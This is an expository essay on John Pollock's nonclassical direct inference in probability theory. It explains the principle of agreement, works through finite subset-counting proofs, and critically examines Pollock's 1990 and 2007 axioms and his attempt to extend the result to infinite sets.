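# Pollock's nonclassical direct inference and the principle of agreement

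## What the inference does and what it presupposes

Nonclassical direct inference is a rule for estimating probabilities for which we have no statistics. The American philosopher John L. Pollock (1940–2009) introduced it in 1984. It applies when we know how common a feature is among things of one kind and want to know how common it is among a narrower kind. Pollock holds that if we have no information about how the narrowing affects the figure, we may expect the figure to stay the same, but we must drop that expectation if we get contrary information.

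Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, illustrates the rule with a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland who has a .07 probability of having a car accident in the course of a year. If we add that his girlfriend's name is Martha, hardly anyone would change the estimate, even though nobody keeps accident figures for drivers whose girlfriends have that name. Let A be having an accident, B being a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, and C having a girlfriend called Martha. The inference goes from prob(A/B) = .07 to prob(A/B&C) = .07, and the general rule replaces .07 with any value r. Pollock describes it as a kind of "principle of insufficient reason", the old idea that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them.

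### Why the probability calculus is not enough

The axioms of probability do not yield this conclusion, obvious as it may seem. Imagine 100,000 such drivers, of whom 7,000 have an accident this year and 200 have a girlfriend called Martha. The accident rate among those 200 would be 1 if all of them were among the 7,000, and 0 if none were. An even spread would put 14 of them among the 7,000, giving a rate of .07, but the axioms do not require an even spread. In general, when r lies strictly between 0 and 1 and we know nothing else, prob(A/B&C) can have any value from 0 to 1. Knowing how many drivers meet the extra condition narrows this range only if many do. If half the drivers had a girlfriend called Martha, their accident rate could be at most .14, since no more than 7,000 of those 50,000 could have an accident.

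Pollock regards this as one instance of a much wider difficulty, which he calls the problem of sparse probability knowledge. If one proposition has a probability of .7 and another of .6, we can infer from the probability calculus only that the probability of both being true is between .3 and .6. To calculate everything we might want to know about 300 simple propositions, we would need about 2^300 probabilities, or roughly 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

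Pollock (2011), in *Reasoning defeasibly about probabilities*, describes a problem that people can solve without a complete set of probabilities. There are 300 blocks on a table, half of them greasy, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. The arm always succeeds with a dry block but only 1 per cent of the time with a greasy one. Pushing a button costs two dollars, removing a block earns a hundred, and there are 300 turns. Most people quickly see that the best plan is to push each button once. But a computer planner that needs a complete set of probabilities must store, for each block, a separate probability of removal given every possible collection of blocks still on the table. The natural shortcut is to assume that the other blocks make no difference to this one. Like the assumption about Martha, this adds a condition to the description and leaves the probability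 unchanged.

People who work with probabilities routinely make such assumptions when they assume statistical independence. A and C are independent relative to B when prob(A&C/B) = prob(A/B) × prob(C/B). Whether or not they are independent, we can find prob(A&C/B) by multiplying prob(C/B) by prob(A/B&C), which is the multiplication rule of the probability calculus. So if prob(C/B) is above zero, A and C are independent relative to B exactly when prob(A/B&C) = prob(A/B). Pollock reports that many people are happy to assume independence in the absence of contrary evidence but balk at nonclassical direct inference. The equivalence makes it hard to defend accepting one and rejecting the other. It does not show that either assumption is justified, and Pollock notes that practitioners tend to make the independence assumption apologetically.

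### Generic, singular and nomic probability

Pollock's justification depends on a particular conception of probability. A generic probability relates two properties. His example is the probability of an adult male of Slavic descent being lactose intolerant, which concerns no particular man. A singular probability attaches to a proposition, such as that Herman, an adult male of Slavic descent, is lactose intolerant. Herman's doctor wants the singular probability, but medical surveys supply generic ones. The two can differ, since a test showing conclusively that Herman is lactose intolerant would make the singular probability 1 without changing the generic one.

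Pollock writes generic probabilities in lower case, so that prob(F/G) is the probability of a G being an F, and singular probabilities in capitals, as PROB(P). The property after the slash is the reference property. In earlier work, including the 2007 manuscript, he called generic probabilities "indefinite" and singular ones "definite". He took "indefinite" from Jackson and Pargetter and later said he had never liked it.

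Pollock's nomic probability (from the Greek word for law) is the proportion of physically possible G's that are F's, where a case is physically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. He counts possible cases along with actual ones because a generic probability can differ from the frequency, which is the share of actual G's that are F's. If someone flips a fair coin once and then destroys it, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, but the probability of heads was .5. Strictly, a physically possible G is a pair of a possible world and an object that has the property G in that world. The definition needs pairs because the same man may drive in one possible world and never learn to in another.

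Pollock expresses proportions among such cases with a proportion function, ρ. For finite sets, ρ(A,B) is the fraction of B's members that are also in A. If four of the ten marbles in a bowl are red, the proportion of red ones is .4. There are infinitely many physically possible drivers, however, so proportions among them can't be found by counting. For infinite sets, Pollock lays down axioms that ρ must satisfy, most of them modelled on what is provably true of finite sets. He doubts that anyone could identify the right function without already relying on the probabilities, so he postulates only that some proportion function matches them. The values still have to come from statistical investigation, as the .07 in the Maryland example does.

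In this framework, narrowing a description means moving from a property to one of its subproperties. C is a subproperty of B when physical law makes every C a B. For example, being a copper wire is a subproperty of being an electrical conductor, although not by definition. B&C is always a subproperty of B, so the Maryland inference narrows a description in this sense. Pollock therefore states a second version of the rule: if C is a subproperty of B and prob(A/B) = r, we should expect prob(A/C) to be r.

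Someone who rejects objective probabilities will not accept this starting point. The most popular theory of probability, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, concerns degrees of belief, and Pollock says it cannot make sense of generic probabilities. A follower of that theory can still reach .07 for Martha's boyfriend by adopting degrees of belief on which accidents and girlfriends' names are independent. But the axioms also permit other degrees of belief, so something else must explain why these are the reasonable ones. Pollock wants to explain it with a mathematical fact about proportions.

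### Reasoning that new information can overturn

Pollock offers a defeasible reason to conclude that the rate for boyfriends of Marthas is .07, which is a reason that supports the conclusion until further information removes the support. He cannot offer a proof, because the rate might not be .07. His *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an everyday example. Things usually fall when released, so I expect my keys to fall when I drop them. I am justified in expecting this, even though it does not follow deductively, but I lose that justification if I learn that somebody has tied the keys to a hook.

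Information of this kind is a defeater, and there are two sorts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, and it may leave us with no view either way. Suppose a newspaper reports that the president is in Guatemala. A television broadcast showing him in Washington would rebut the report, while discovering that the newspaper invents its foreign news would undercut it.

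Pollock uses the newspaper example to illustrate the statistical syllogism, the one rule about reasoning with probabilities that he takes as basic. We believe the report because most reports of that sort in newspapers of that sort are true. Under this rule, if prob(F/G) is at least r, where r is greater than .5, then c's being a G is a defeasible reason for believing that c is an F, and the reason is stronger the higher r is. The rule also requires F to be projectible with respect to G, a condition from Nelson Goodman's work on induction that excludes contrived properties. Pollock concedes that "no one has a good analysis" of projectibility. More specific information about c can defeat the inference if it lowers the probability that c is an F.

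### Reichenbach's rule and the two forms of direct inference

Philosophers had long discussed a related inference, usually called direct inference, from statistics about a class to a probability about an individual. Insurers use it when they set premiums. The standard difficulty is that every individual belongs to many classes with different statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives the example of a neighbour's dog called Flint. If 5 per cent of dogs have fleas, we might put the probability that Flint has fleas at .05, but Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and perhaps a brown one, and each of these classes may have its own rate. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable figures. If we know the rate for dachshunds, it replaces the rate for dogs.

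Reichenbach's rule does not always select a class. Thorn supposes that 60 per cent of small-breed dogs and 40 per cent of boarhounds live at least twelve years, that dachshunds belong to both groups, and that we have no figures for dachshunds. Neither group includes the other, and in such cases Reichenbach advised making no judgement. For a long time, few philosophers defended the preference for narrower classes. In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn has since argued that, in a certain range of situations, this preference makes personal probabilities as accurate as they can be.

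Reichenbach's rule applies only to classes for which we have known figures. However narrow the class we choose, the individual also belongs to narrower ones for which we have none. Tom, a young man in Maryland, belongs to the class of drivers whose girlfriends are called Martha, and an insurer that quotes him a premium based on .07 acts as if the unknown rate for that class were not importantly different. Nonclassical direct inference makes this assumption explicit and gives it a justification of its own.

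Pollock calls an inference from a generic probability to a singular one classical direct inference, as in the step from prob(A/B) = .07 to a probability of .07 that Tom will have an accident. Nonclassical direct inference goes from one generic probability to another, and its conclusion here is about boyfriends of Marthas in general. In *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990), Pollock says that probabilists had "entirely overlooked" the nonclassical form. He also derives the classical rule from the nonclassical one, the reverse of what one might expect, by treating a singular probability as a special sort of generic probability.

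### How the theory developed

Pollock developed this position in stages. *A theory of direct inference* (1983) proposed precise versions of Reichenbach's principles. *Foundations for direct inference* (1984) contained the nonclassical rule and a restricted form of the theorem about sets that the rule rests on. In his 1990 book, Pollock made both part of a general theory of probability and induction, which he summarised in *The theory of nomic probability* (*Synthese*, 1992).

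The book's support for the rule had a weak point. Pollock derived the principle of agreement for nomic probabilities from axioms about proportions that he called "exotic". He admitted that these were riskier than his other axioms and that the intuitively attractive candidates for them are jointly inconsistent. He regarded the principle as more certain than the axioms, so the derivation could explain why it was true but could not justify believing it. The 2007 manuscript instead relies on theorems about finite sets, and gives the proofs at length. In a shorter, undated version of *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock says that the book's defence was complex and that the rule now follows "very simply". The 2011 *Synthese* paper, published posthumously, presents the later theory without the proofs.

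In this later form the argument starts from the principle of agreement, the finite theorem that nearly all subsets of a large finite set contain about the same proportion of A's as the whole set. Pollock then extends the result to infinite sets, because the physically possible drivers form one. Since nomic probabilities are proportions in such sets, this yields a second-order probability, or a probability about probabilities. For any margin we choose, however small, the probability is 1 that a subproperty of B has a probability of A within that margin of r. Pollock calls r the expectable value of prob(A/B&C). The statistical syllogism turns this result into a rule of inference about a single subproperty, such as being a young male driver in Maryland who has a girlfriend called Martha. Before relying on the inference, we must check for defeaters. If the extra condition were living in Baltimore,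 and we knew that young male drivers there had an accident rate of .12, we could no longer use .07.

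## Counting subsets: the finite principle of agreement

Pollock approaches the principle of agreement through a simpler question. Suppose someone is about to select a subset of 10,000,000 objects and asks us how many members it will have. The answer "approximately 5,000,000" will almost certainly be right if every subset counts equally, an assumption that needs its own defence. Most people would protest that there is no way to tell, since the number could be anything from 0 to 10,000,000, but about 99 per cent of the subsets have a number of members within .08 per cent of 5,000,000, or 4,000 either way.

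We can see why from a set of four objects. It has 16 subsets: one with no members, four with one member, six with two, four with three, and one with all four. There are more ways to pick half the objects than to pick none or all of them. In general, a set of n objects has n!/(m!(n − m)!) subsets with m members, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Mathematicians call this number "n choose m". Its graph against m is a hump that peaks at n/2 and becomes narrower relative to n as n grows. Pollock plots it for sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 objects and calls the limiting shape "needle-like".

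Pollock's proof compares the number of subsets of the most common size, about n/2, with the number whose size differs from that by a fixed fraction k of n. The first number is more than (1 + 2k)^(kn − 1) times the second, and this factor grows without limit as n does. With 10,000,000 objects and k = .01, there are over 10^860 times as many subsets with 5,000,000 members as with 5,100,000. Since there are only n + 1 possible sizes, the subsets with sizes far from n/2 together make up a share of the total that approaches zero as n grows. Pollock calls the result the Finite Indifference Principle. For any margin and any share of exceptions, however small, there is a number N such that in every finite set with more than N members, all but that share of the subsets contain half of the members to within that margin.

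Pollock considers this principle only occasionally useful and offers it as a template for the principle of agreement, which has the same form but concerns what subsets contain instead of how big they are.

### The two versions of the principle

The 2007 manuscript has two versions of the Finite Principle of Agreement, both about three subsets of a larger finite set U. Pollock calls these subsets X, Y and Z, but this section uses A, B and C to match the Maryland example (A for accidents, B for young male drivers, C for girlfriends called Martha). If U is everyone in Maryland, B∩C, the overlap of B and C, is the set of young male drivers with a girlfriend called Martha.

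In the overlap version, a, b, c and r are numbers from 0 to 1. For every ε and δ above 0, there is a number N such that, if U is finite and has more than N members, then

ρ( |ρ(A, B∩C) − r| ≤ δ / A, B, C ⊆ U & ρ(A, B) = r & ρ(A, U) = a & ρ(B, U) = b & ρ(C, U) = c ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The outer ρ is a proportion among arrangements, where an arrangement is one way of choosing the three sets from U. The conditions after the slash determine which arrangements are counted. A, B and C must be subsets of U (⊆ means "is a subset of"), they must contain the shares a, b and c of U's members, and the proportion of A's among the B's must be r. The feature whose frequency we want to know is before the slash. It is that the proportion of A's in the overlap B∩C differs from r by no more than δ. δ is the margin of error, and ε is the share of arrangements that may fall outside it. In words, at least 1 − ε of the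 arrangements that meet the conditions give B∩C nearly the same proportion of A's as B.

The subset version places C inside B from the start, so that C can stand in for the overlap:

ρ( |ρ(A, C) − r| ≤ δ / A, B, C ⊆ U & C ⊆ B & ρ(A, B) = r & ρ(A, U) = a & ρ(B, U) = b & ρ(C, U) = c ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Pollock regards the two versions as equivalent and finds the subset version more convenient. The overlap version underlies the inference from prob(A/B) to prob(A/B&C), and the subset version underlies the inference to a subproperty of B.

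The condition on c makes C a fixed share of U, so C grows with U. This is how the requirement that subsets be large enters the theorem. The value of a does not affect the result, because the proportion among the B's depends only on the A's inside B.

Some combinations of values are impossible. If a tenth of U are B's and 7 per cent of the B's are A's, then a must be at least .007. In the subset version, c cannot exceed b. Both b and c must also be above 0, because a proportion of an empty overlap is undefined. Pollock (2009), in *Probabilities for AI*, adds that r cannot be irrational, such as 1/√2, since every proportion in a finite set is a ratio of whole numbers. Rational values can also be impossible for some sizes of U. For example, no subset of 1,001 objects contains exactly half of them.

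In 2007 Pollock required only that the conditions be consistent with the probability calculus. In the shorter version of the manuscript, he sets a stricter requirement, that the conditions be "finitely unbounded", meaning that for any number N, there is some size of U at which at least N arrangements meet them.

### A short proof

The subset version follows from a few facts about sampling. Suppose B has n members, of which rn are A's. To form an m-member subset of B with exactly k A's, we choose k of the rn A's and m − k of the n − rn other members. The number of such subsets is therefore (rn choose k) × (n − rn choose m − k). The resulting distribution of k across all m-member subsets is the hypergeometric distribution.

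Take a set of 10 objects, 6 of them A's, and its five-member subsets, of which there are 252.

| A's in the subset | Proportion of A's | Ways to choose the A's × the others | Number of subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6 × 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 40% | 15 × 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 60% | 20 × 6 | 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 15 × 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 100% | 6 × 1 | 6 |

Every five-member subset contains at least one A, because only four objects are not A's. Of the 252 subsets, 120 are exactly 60 per cent A's, as the whole set is. Another 120 differ from that figure by 20 percentage points, so 240 are within 20 points of it.

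For larger sets we need the average proportion of A's in the m-member subsets and the typical distance from that average. Each member of B belongs to a fraction m/n of these subsets, so a subset contains rn × m/n = rm A's on average. Dividing by m gives an average proportion of exactly r.

The variance is the average squared distance from this value. To find it, we need to know how often two particular A's occur together, and any given pair belongs to m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of the subsets. If a subset contains k A's, then k² is the number of ordered pairs we can form from them, including each A paired with itself. There are rn pairs of an A with itself and rn(rn − 1) pairs of different A's, so the average of k² is

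rn × m/n + rn(rn − 1) × m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)).

Subtracting the square of the average, (rm)², gives the variance of the number of A's. Dividing that by m² gives the variance of the proportion:

r(1 − r)(n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

For the ten objects this is .24 × 5/(5 × 9), or about .027, and we get the same figure by averaging the squared distances in the table.

Chebyshev's inequality completes the proof. Suppose the proportion in a share s of the subsets differs from r by δ or more. Those subsets contribute at least s × δ² to the variance, and the others contribute at least zero, so s is at most the variance divided by δ². Since r(1 − r) is never above 1/4 and (n − m)/(n − 1) is never above 1, s is at most 1/(4mδ²).

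This bound depends on the size of the subset, not the size of the set it comes from. Pollsters rely on this when they interview about as many people in a large country as in a small one. For a margin of 5 percentage points and no more than 1 per cent exceptions, subsets of 10,000 members are always enough.

In the subset version of the principle, m is c times the number of members in U, so the exceptions are below ε once U has more than 1/(4cεδ²) members. We can use this number as N. The same bound applies to every choice of A and B that meets the conditions, so it also applies to all the arrangements together.

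The overlap version needs one more step, because the size of B∩C can vary. Every subset of B of a given size is the overlap in the same number of arrangements, since there are equally many ways to choose the rest of C from outside B. The bound therefore applies with m as the size of the overlap. The overlap is also nearly always large. By the same reasoning, applied to C as a subset of U, the proportion of C's members that are in B is nearly always close to b. So in nearly all arrangements the overlap contains about a fraction b × c of U's members, and this number grows with U.

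### How quickly the exceptions become rare

Now let B have 1,000 members, 600 of them A's, and consider its subsets with 500 members. The variance of the proportion of A's is about .00024, so the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. A subset whose proportion differs from 60 per cent by 5 points is therefore more than three standard deviations from the average. About 99.9 per cent of the subsets are within 5 points of 60 per cent. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only about 90 per cent, because it does not use the shape of the distribution.

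The next table has the same 60 per cent of A's throughout, and each subset contains half of the set.

| Members of the set | Members of the subset | Subsets with exactly 60% A's | Subsets within 5 points of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 48% | 48% |
| 100 | 50 | 16% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.6% | over 99.9999% |

As the sets grow, exact agreement becomes rarer because subsets can have more possible proportions, but approximate agreement becomes more common. The principle would therefore be false without the margin δ.

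The Maryland example is less favourable. Of the 100,000 drivers imagined earlier, 7,000 have an accident and 200 have a girlfriend called Martha. About 99.6 per cent of all subsets of 200 drivers have an accident rate within 5 percentage points of 7 per cent, but a range of 2 to 12 per cent would be of little use to an insurer. Only about half of the subsets have a rate between 6 and 8 per cent. A group of 200 is too small for close agreement, even when it comes from a large population. Pollock's inference is about the infinitely many physically possible drivers, so he needs the limit of the proportion of subsets that agree. The finite figures indicate how fast that proportion approaches its limit.

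### Pollock's proof by cells

Pollock himself takes a longer route, because he wants a method that will work for many principles besides agreement. Three sets A, B and C divide U into eight cells. One contains the objects that belong to all three sets, another those that belong to A and B but not C, and so on. If U has u members, the number of ways to divide them into cells of sizes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is the multinomial count,

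u!/(x₁! × x₂! × x₃! × …).

We can split four objects into two cells of two, for instance, in 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways, the same six as before. Pollock looks for the cell sizes that allow the most arrangements, which are the sizes that make the denominator as small as possible.

The method is easiest to follow for the subset version, where only the cells inside B matter. Suppose again that B has n members and C has m, and let k be the number of A's in C. The four cells then have these sizes:

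- A's in C: k
- other members of C: m − k
- A's in B but not in C: rn − k
- the rest of B: n − rn − m + k

If we raise k by one, we multiply the number of arrangements by

(m − k)(rn − k)/((k + 1)(n − rn − m + k + 1)).

This factor is above 1 below the peak, about 1 at the peak, and below 1 past it. In large sets the two added 1's make no difference, so the peak is where (m − k)(rn − k) = k(n − rn − m + k). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves rmn = kn, so k = rm. The most common proportion of A's in C is therefore r.

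In the overlap version, the sizes of A∩C, B∩C and A∩B∩C are all unknown, and Pollock has to solve three equations at once. In the solution, these sets contain the shares a × c, b × c and r × b × c of U, respectively. The proportion of A's in B∩C is the third share divided by the second, which is again r. A LISP program that Pollock wrote generated this part of the proof. He reports that he was surprised to find the commercial algebra systems Mathematica and Maple ineffective at solving such equations.

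Pollock must still show that nearly all arrangements are close to the peak. He uses Stirling's formula, which approximates n! as √(2πn) × (n/e)^n when n is large. He shifts the cell sizes away from the peak by a fixed fraction of u and divides the number of arrangements at the peak by the number after the shift. Some cells grow and others shrink by the same total, so most of the terms cancel, and the ratio behaves like a fixed number raised to the power u. Pollock proves that this number is always above 1, using the fact that the ordinary average of unequal positive numbers is greater than their geometric mean.

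In a set that is 60 per cent A's, a subset at the peak that contains half of the set divides it into cells of 30, 20, 30 and 20 per cent. If the subset has 65 per cent A's instead, the cells are 32.5, 17.5, 27.5 and 22.5 per cent, and the fixed number is about 1.0052. This is close to 1, but raised to the power 1,000 it is about 180, so a set of 1,000 has roughly 180 times as many subsets of this size with 60 per cent A's as with 65 per cent. A set of 10,000 has more than 10^22 times as many, so the peak becomes needle-like as the set grows.

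Pollock passes quickly over two steps here. A peak far higher than every other value need not contain nearly all the arrangements, because the number of other values also grows with u. But that number grows only like a power of u, while the ratio grows exponentially, so the other values become negligible even when added together. Pollock also shifts the unknown sizes one at a time, although in the overlap version all three can change together. This does no harm because the logarithm of the approximate count is a concave function of the sizes (it curves downwards in every direction), so it has a single peak and falls away from it in every direction.

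For agreement alone, the proof from Chebyshev's inequality is simpler and gives a definite value for N. Pollock's method establishes only that some N exists, but it covers any finite collection of linear constraints, provided that enough arrangements satisfy them. A linear constraint either fixes one proportion or relates several by a linear equation. Under any such collection, each further proportion has one value that nearly all arrangements come close to. For example, if the proportion of A's among the C's is r and the proportion of B's is s, the proportion that are both A's and B's is nearly always close to r × s. Pollock calls the general result the Probable Proportions Theorem. It is a theorem of set theory and needs none of his axioms about infinite sets. He remarks that "thus far the mathematics is not philosophically questionable".

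### Why only large subsets, and only nearly all of them

The principle has to be about large subsets because the proportion of A's in a one-member subset is always either 0 or 100 per cent. If 60 per cent of a set are A's, every one-member subset differs from that figure by at least 40 percentage points, however large the set is.

Enlarging the whole set does not make agreement more common if the subsets stay small. In the set of ten, 95 per cent of the five-member subsets were within 20 points of 60 per cent. In a set of a million with the same proportion of A's, only about 84 per cent are. The figure is higher for the set of ten because each subset contains half of the set, and half of a set cannot differ from the whole as easily as a tiny part can.

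If we count subsets of every size together, the small ones make up a tiny share of the total. A set of 1,000 objects has 1,000 one-member subsets but about 10^301 subsets in all, and by the Finite Indifference Principle nearly all of them contain about half of the objects. We need to require that subsets be large only when we fix their size in advance, as Pollock does with c.

Some large subsets are exceptions. In the set of 1,000, the 600 A's form a subset whose proportion of A's is 1, and the other 400 objects form a subset whose proportion is 0. Exceptions remain possible until a subset is almost the whole set. If we take all 600 A's and add 323 other objects, we get a subset of 923 members that is still slightly more than 65 per cent A's. In every subset of 924 or more members, the proportion of A's is within 5 points of 60 per cent.

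Subsets that consist entirely of A's are very rare, however. They make up 6 of the 252 five-member subsets of the ten objects, or 1 in 42. Among the 500-member subsets of the 1,000 objects, the proportion is (600 choose 500) / (1,000 choose 500), or roughly 1 in 10^183.

Pollock gives a formula for subsets of all sizes. If a share s of N objects belongs to a set G, then those objects have 2^(sN) subsets, while the whole set has 2^N. The share of subsets that lie inside G is therefore 1/2^((1 − s)N). For the ten objects, with the six A's as G, this is 64 of 1,024 subsets, or 1 in 16. For the 1,000 objects, it is 1 in 2^400, or about 1 in 10^120.

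These subsets are rare, but there are still many of them. The 600 A's alone have 2^600 subsets, more than 10^180, all containing only A's. Most exceptions are much milder. Roughly one in a thousand 500-member subsets falls outside the 5-point margin, and most of those miss it by less than a percentage point.

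## Extending the result to properties with infinitely many instances

The finite theorem does not yet apply to Pollock's probabilities. Pollock assumes that any property compatible with the laws of nature has infinitely many possible instances, because there are infinitely many possible worlds in which something has that property.

Counting does not settle proportions in an infinite set, because the answer depends on the order in which we count. If we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of the list is even. If we instead put two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the list is even. Letting a finite set grow without end does not extend the finite theorem to infinite sets either, because the set is still finite at every step. We need further assumptions to connect the finite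 and infinite cases, and Pollock tried one set of them in 1990 and another in 2007.

### The exotic axioms of 1990

In his book, Pollock called the infinite version of the principle AGREE. According to AGREE, if prob(A/B) = r, then for every margin above 0 the probability is 1 that a subproperty of B has a probability of A within that margin of r. His ordinary axioms for proportions, which he considered completely unproblematic, were too weak to prove this, so he added the "exotic" axioms.

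The first concerns sets of pairs. Pollock counts two sets as the same size if each makes up the same proportion of the two combined. He then relates the size of a two-dimensional set to the sizes of its one-dimensional slices. The pairs of whole numbers x and y form a grid of points, with a column for each x and a row for each y. If two sets of points have slices of the same size in every column, it is natural to conclude that the sets are the same size.

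In the set of points above the diagonal, where y is greater than x, column 5 lacks only its first five points, and every other column also lacks only finitely many. Finitely many points are a zero share of an infinite column, so the part of each column in the set is the same size as the full column, and the set should be as large as the whole grid. But the same reasoning applies to the rows of the remaining points. Row 5 lacks only its first four points, and every other row lacks only finitely many, so this set should also be as large as the whole grid. The two sets have no point in common, so they cannot each make up the whole grid.

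This example, which is not Pollock's, shows how intuitive axioms of this kind can conflict. Such conflicts are why Pollock offered his derivation of AGREE only as an explanation, which does not help someone who doubts AGREE.

### The axioms of 2007

In the 2007 manuscript, Pollock assumes that the standard axioms for conditional probability hold for all proportions. He adds three principles that are theorems for finite sets and extends them to infinite sets.

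- The Finite Set Principle allows us to replace subsets with sequences. The proportion of N-member subsets of B that have some feature is the same as the proportion of sequences of N distinct members of B whose members form a set with that feature. For finite sets this holds because we can put any N objects in the same number of orders.
- The Projection Principle concerns averages. If the proportion of F's is between p and q in every group, it is between p and q overall. For example, if every county in Maryland has an accident rate between 5 and 9 per cent, so does the state.
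- The Crossproduct Principle concerns pairs. If W × X is the set of all pairs with a first member from W and a second from X, then ρ(W × X, Y × Z) = ρ(W, Y) · ρ(X, Z). If 7,000 of 100,000 drivers have an accident, then 49 million of the 10 billion ordered pairs of drivers consist of two who do, and .0049 is .07 squared.

Pollock calls these assumptions "fairly conservative" and notes that his new Projection Principle is weaker than his 1990 principle of the same name. His later versions list a fourth principle, Universality: if A is a subset of B, then ρ(B, A) = 1. This principle is redundant because it is already among the standard axioms.

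Pollock often heard the objection that the Crossproduct Principle conceals an assumption of statistical independence. If it did, his argument might be circular, because nonclassical direct inference is equivalent to a default assumption of independence. He replies that the objection rests on confusing proportions with probabilities. We find proportions in a finite set by counting its members, and the number of pairs drawn from two finite sets is the product of their sizes, so independence has no meaning here. We can't count the members of infinite sets, but Pollock says that "the algebra is the same".

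The reply is right about finite sets and answers the charge of circularity. The principle concerns the first and second members of a pair, when the pairs include every combination, so it does not imply that accidents are independent of girlfriends' names. But the reply is insufficient for infinite sets, because there the proportions of W in Y and of X in Z do not determine the proportion among pairs. Multiplying them is a natural choice, but it is one of several and therefore an assumption. The proof below relies on this assumption where an ordinary law of large numbers relies on independent sampling.

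### A law of large numbers for proportions

Pollock first proves a law about finite samples from an infinite set. If B is infinite and ρ(A, B) = p, then for every ε and δ above 0 there is an N such that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the finite subsets of B with N or more members have a proportion of A's within δ of p. This law does not yet establish the principle of agreement, which must cover infinite subsets such as the set of physically possible drivers with a girlfriend called Martha.

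The proof has five steps.

1. By the Finite Set Principle, we can consider sequences of N distinct members of B in place of N-member subsets.
2. A sequence has a proportion r of A's if exactly rN of its places contain A's. There are N!/((rN)! × ((1 − r)N)!) ways to choose those places, and no sequence fits more than one of them.
3. By the Crossproduct Principle, the proportion of sequences that fit any one choice is p^(rN) × (1 − p)^((1 − r)N).
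4. Adding these equal proportions gives the number in step 2 multiplied by the proportion in step 3. This is the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of rN heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.
5. As N grows, the binomial distribution concentrates around p.

Suppose 60 per cent of B are A's and we take three members. Two A's and one other object can come in three orders, each with a proportion of .6 × .6 × .4 = .144, so .432 of the samples contain exactly two A's. For samples of N members, the variance of the proportion of A's is p(1 − p)/N. The variance for finite sets approaches this value as the whole set grows and the sample size stays fixed. Chebyshev's inequality then completes the proof as before. The law covers all sample sizes from N upwards, so we also need Projection to combine the sizes, though Pollock does not say so.

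Step 3 contains a gap. The Crossproduct Principle covers all sequences from B, including those that repeat an object, but step 1 allowed only sequences of distinct objects. In a finite set of ten objects, six of them A's, the proportion of triples of distinct objects that consist of two A's followed by a non-A is (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8), or about .167, rather than the .144 given by the principle. With 1,000 objects, 600 of them A's, it is about .1442. The difference shrinks as the set grows because repeats become rarer, so the proof requires that their share be exactly zero in an infinite set.

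We can derive this from Pollock's other axioms. Take any two members of B. By counting, each is half of the pair, so by the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities each has half of the pair's share of B. All members of B therefore have the same share, which must be 0, because otherwise enough of them would add up to more than 1. In ordered pairs from B, whatever the second member is, the first members identical to it are a zero share of B. By Projection, pairs with a repeat are then a zero share of all ordered pairs. A sequence of N members has only N(N − 1)/2 pairs of places where a repeat could occur, and a finite number of zero shares adds up to zero, so sequences with repeats are a zero share of all sequences. Leaving them out therefore changes none of the proportions, and step 3 is correct.

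This repair applies Projection to a feature that involves both members of a pair, whereas Pollock states it only for a feature of one member, though he uses the wider form in his next proof. We can avoid Projection if we assume that, for any number k, B divides into k parts of equal size. A pair that repeats an object has both members in the same part, and by the Crossproduct Principle only 1/k of all pairs do. Since k can be as large as we like, the share of pairs with a repeat must be 0.

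### From finite samples to infinite subsets

The next theorem, the Limit Principle for Proportions, converts any of Pollock's finite limit theorems into a statement about infinite sets. Pollock later calls it his crucial "bridge theorem". To apply it to agreement, let U now be an infinite set, and call any choice of A, B and C in U that meets the conditions of the subset version an arrangement. An arrangement agrees if the proportion of A's in C is within δ of r. The Limit Principle implies that the proportion of arrangements in U that agree is 1.

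Pollock argues as follows.

1. Let s be the proportion of arrangements in U that agree.
2. By the law of large numbers for proportions, nearly all large finite subsets U* of U are such that the proportion of arrangements in U* that agree is close to s.
3. By the finite theorem, this proportion is at least 1 − ε in every large enough finite U*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 hold for every ε, however small, so s must be 1.

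Pollock uses the same δ for how closely C must match B and for how close the proportion in step 2 must be to s. This error is easy to correct by making the second margin a separate number that can be as small as we like.

Step 2 is a more serious problem. The law of large numbers concerns a set and finite samples of its members. Since s is a proportion of arrangements, the set must be all the arrangements in U, and a sample is a finite batch of them. The law implies that in nearly all large batches the proportion that agree is close to s. But U* is a sample of drivers, and the law does not apply to the arrangements in U*, which are all the ways of choosing three sets from those drivers.

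No arrangement in U* is an arrangement in U. In an arrangement in U, C has to make up a share c of U, and c is above 0. But every subset of U* is finite, and a finite set makes up a zero share of an infinite one. We therefore can't use information about batches of arrangements in U to draw conclusions about the arrangements in U*.

In the shorter version of the manuscript, Pollock revises the proof but not this step. He observes that the collection of arrangements in U is infinite, as the law requires, and then draws the same conclusion about finite subsets of U.

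So the proof does not establish the Limit Principle, although the principle may still be true. Counting subsets cannot settle whether it is. In a large finite set, subsets that consist entirely of A's are extremely rare. But if B is an infinite set whose members we can list one after another, and infinitely many of them are A's, then we can pair the subsets consisting entirely of A's one to one with all the subsets of B. To say that the all-A subsets are still a negligible share, we need an assumption about proportions among infinite subsets, and none of the 2007 axioms connects these proportions with those among the subsets of finite samples.

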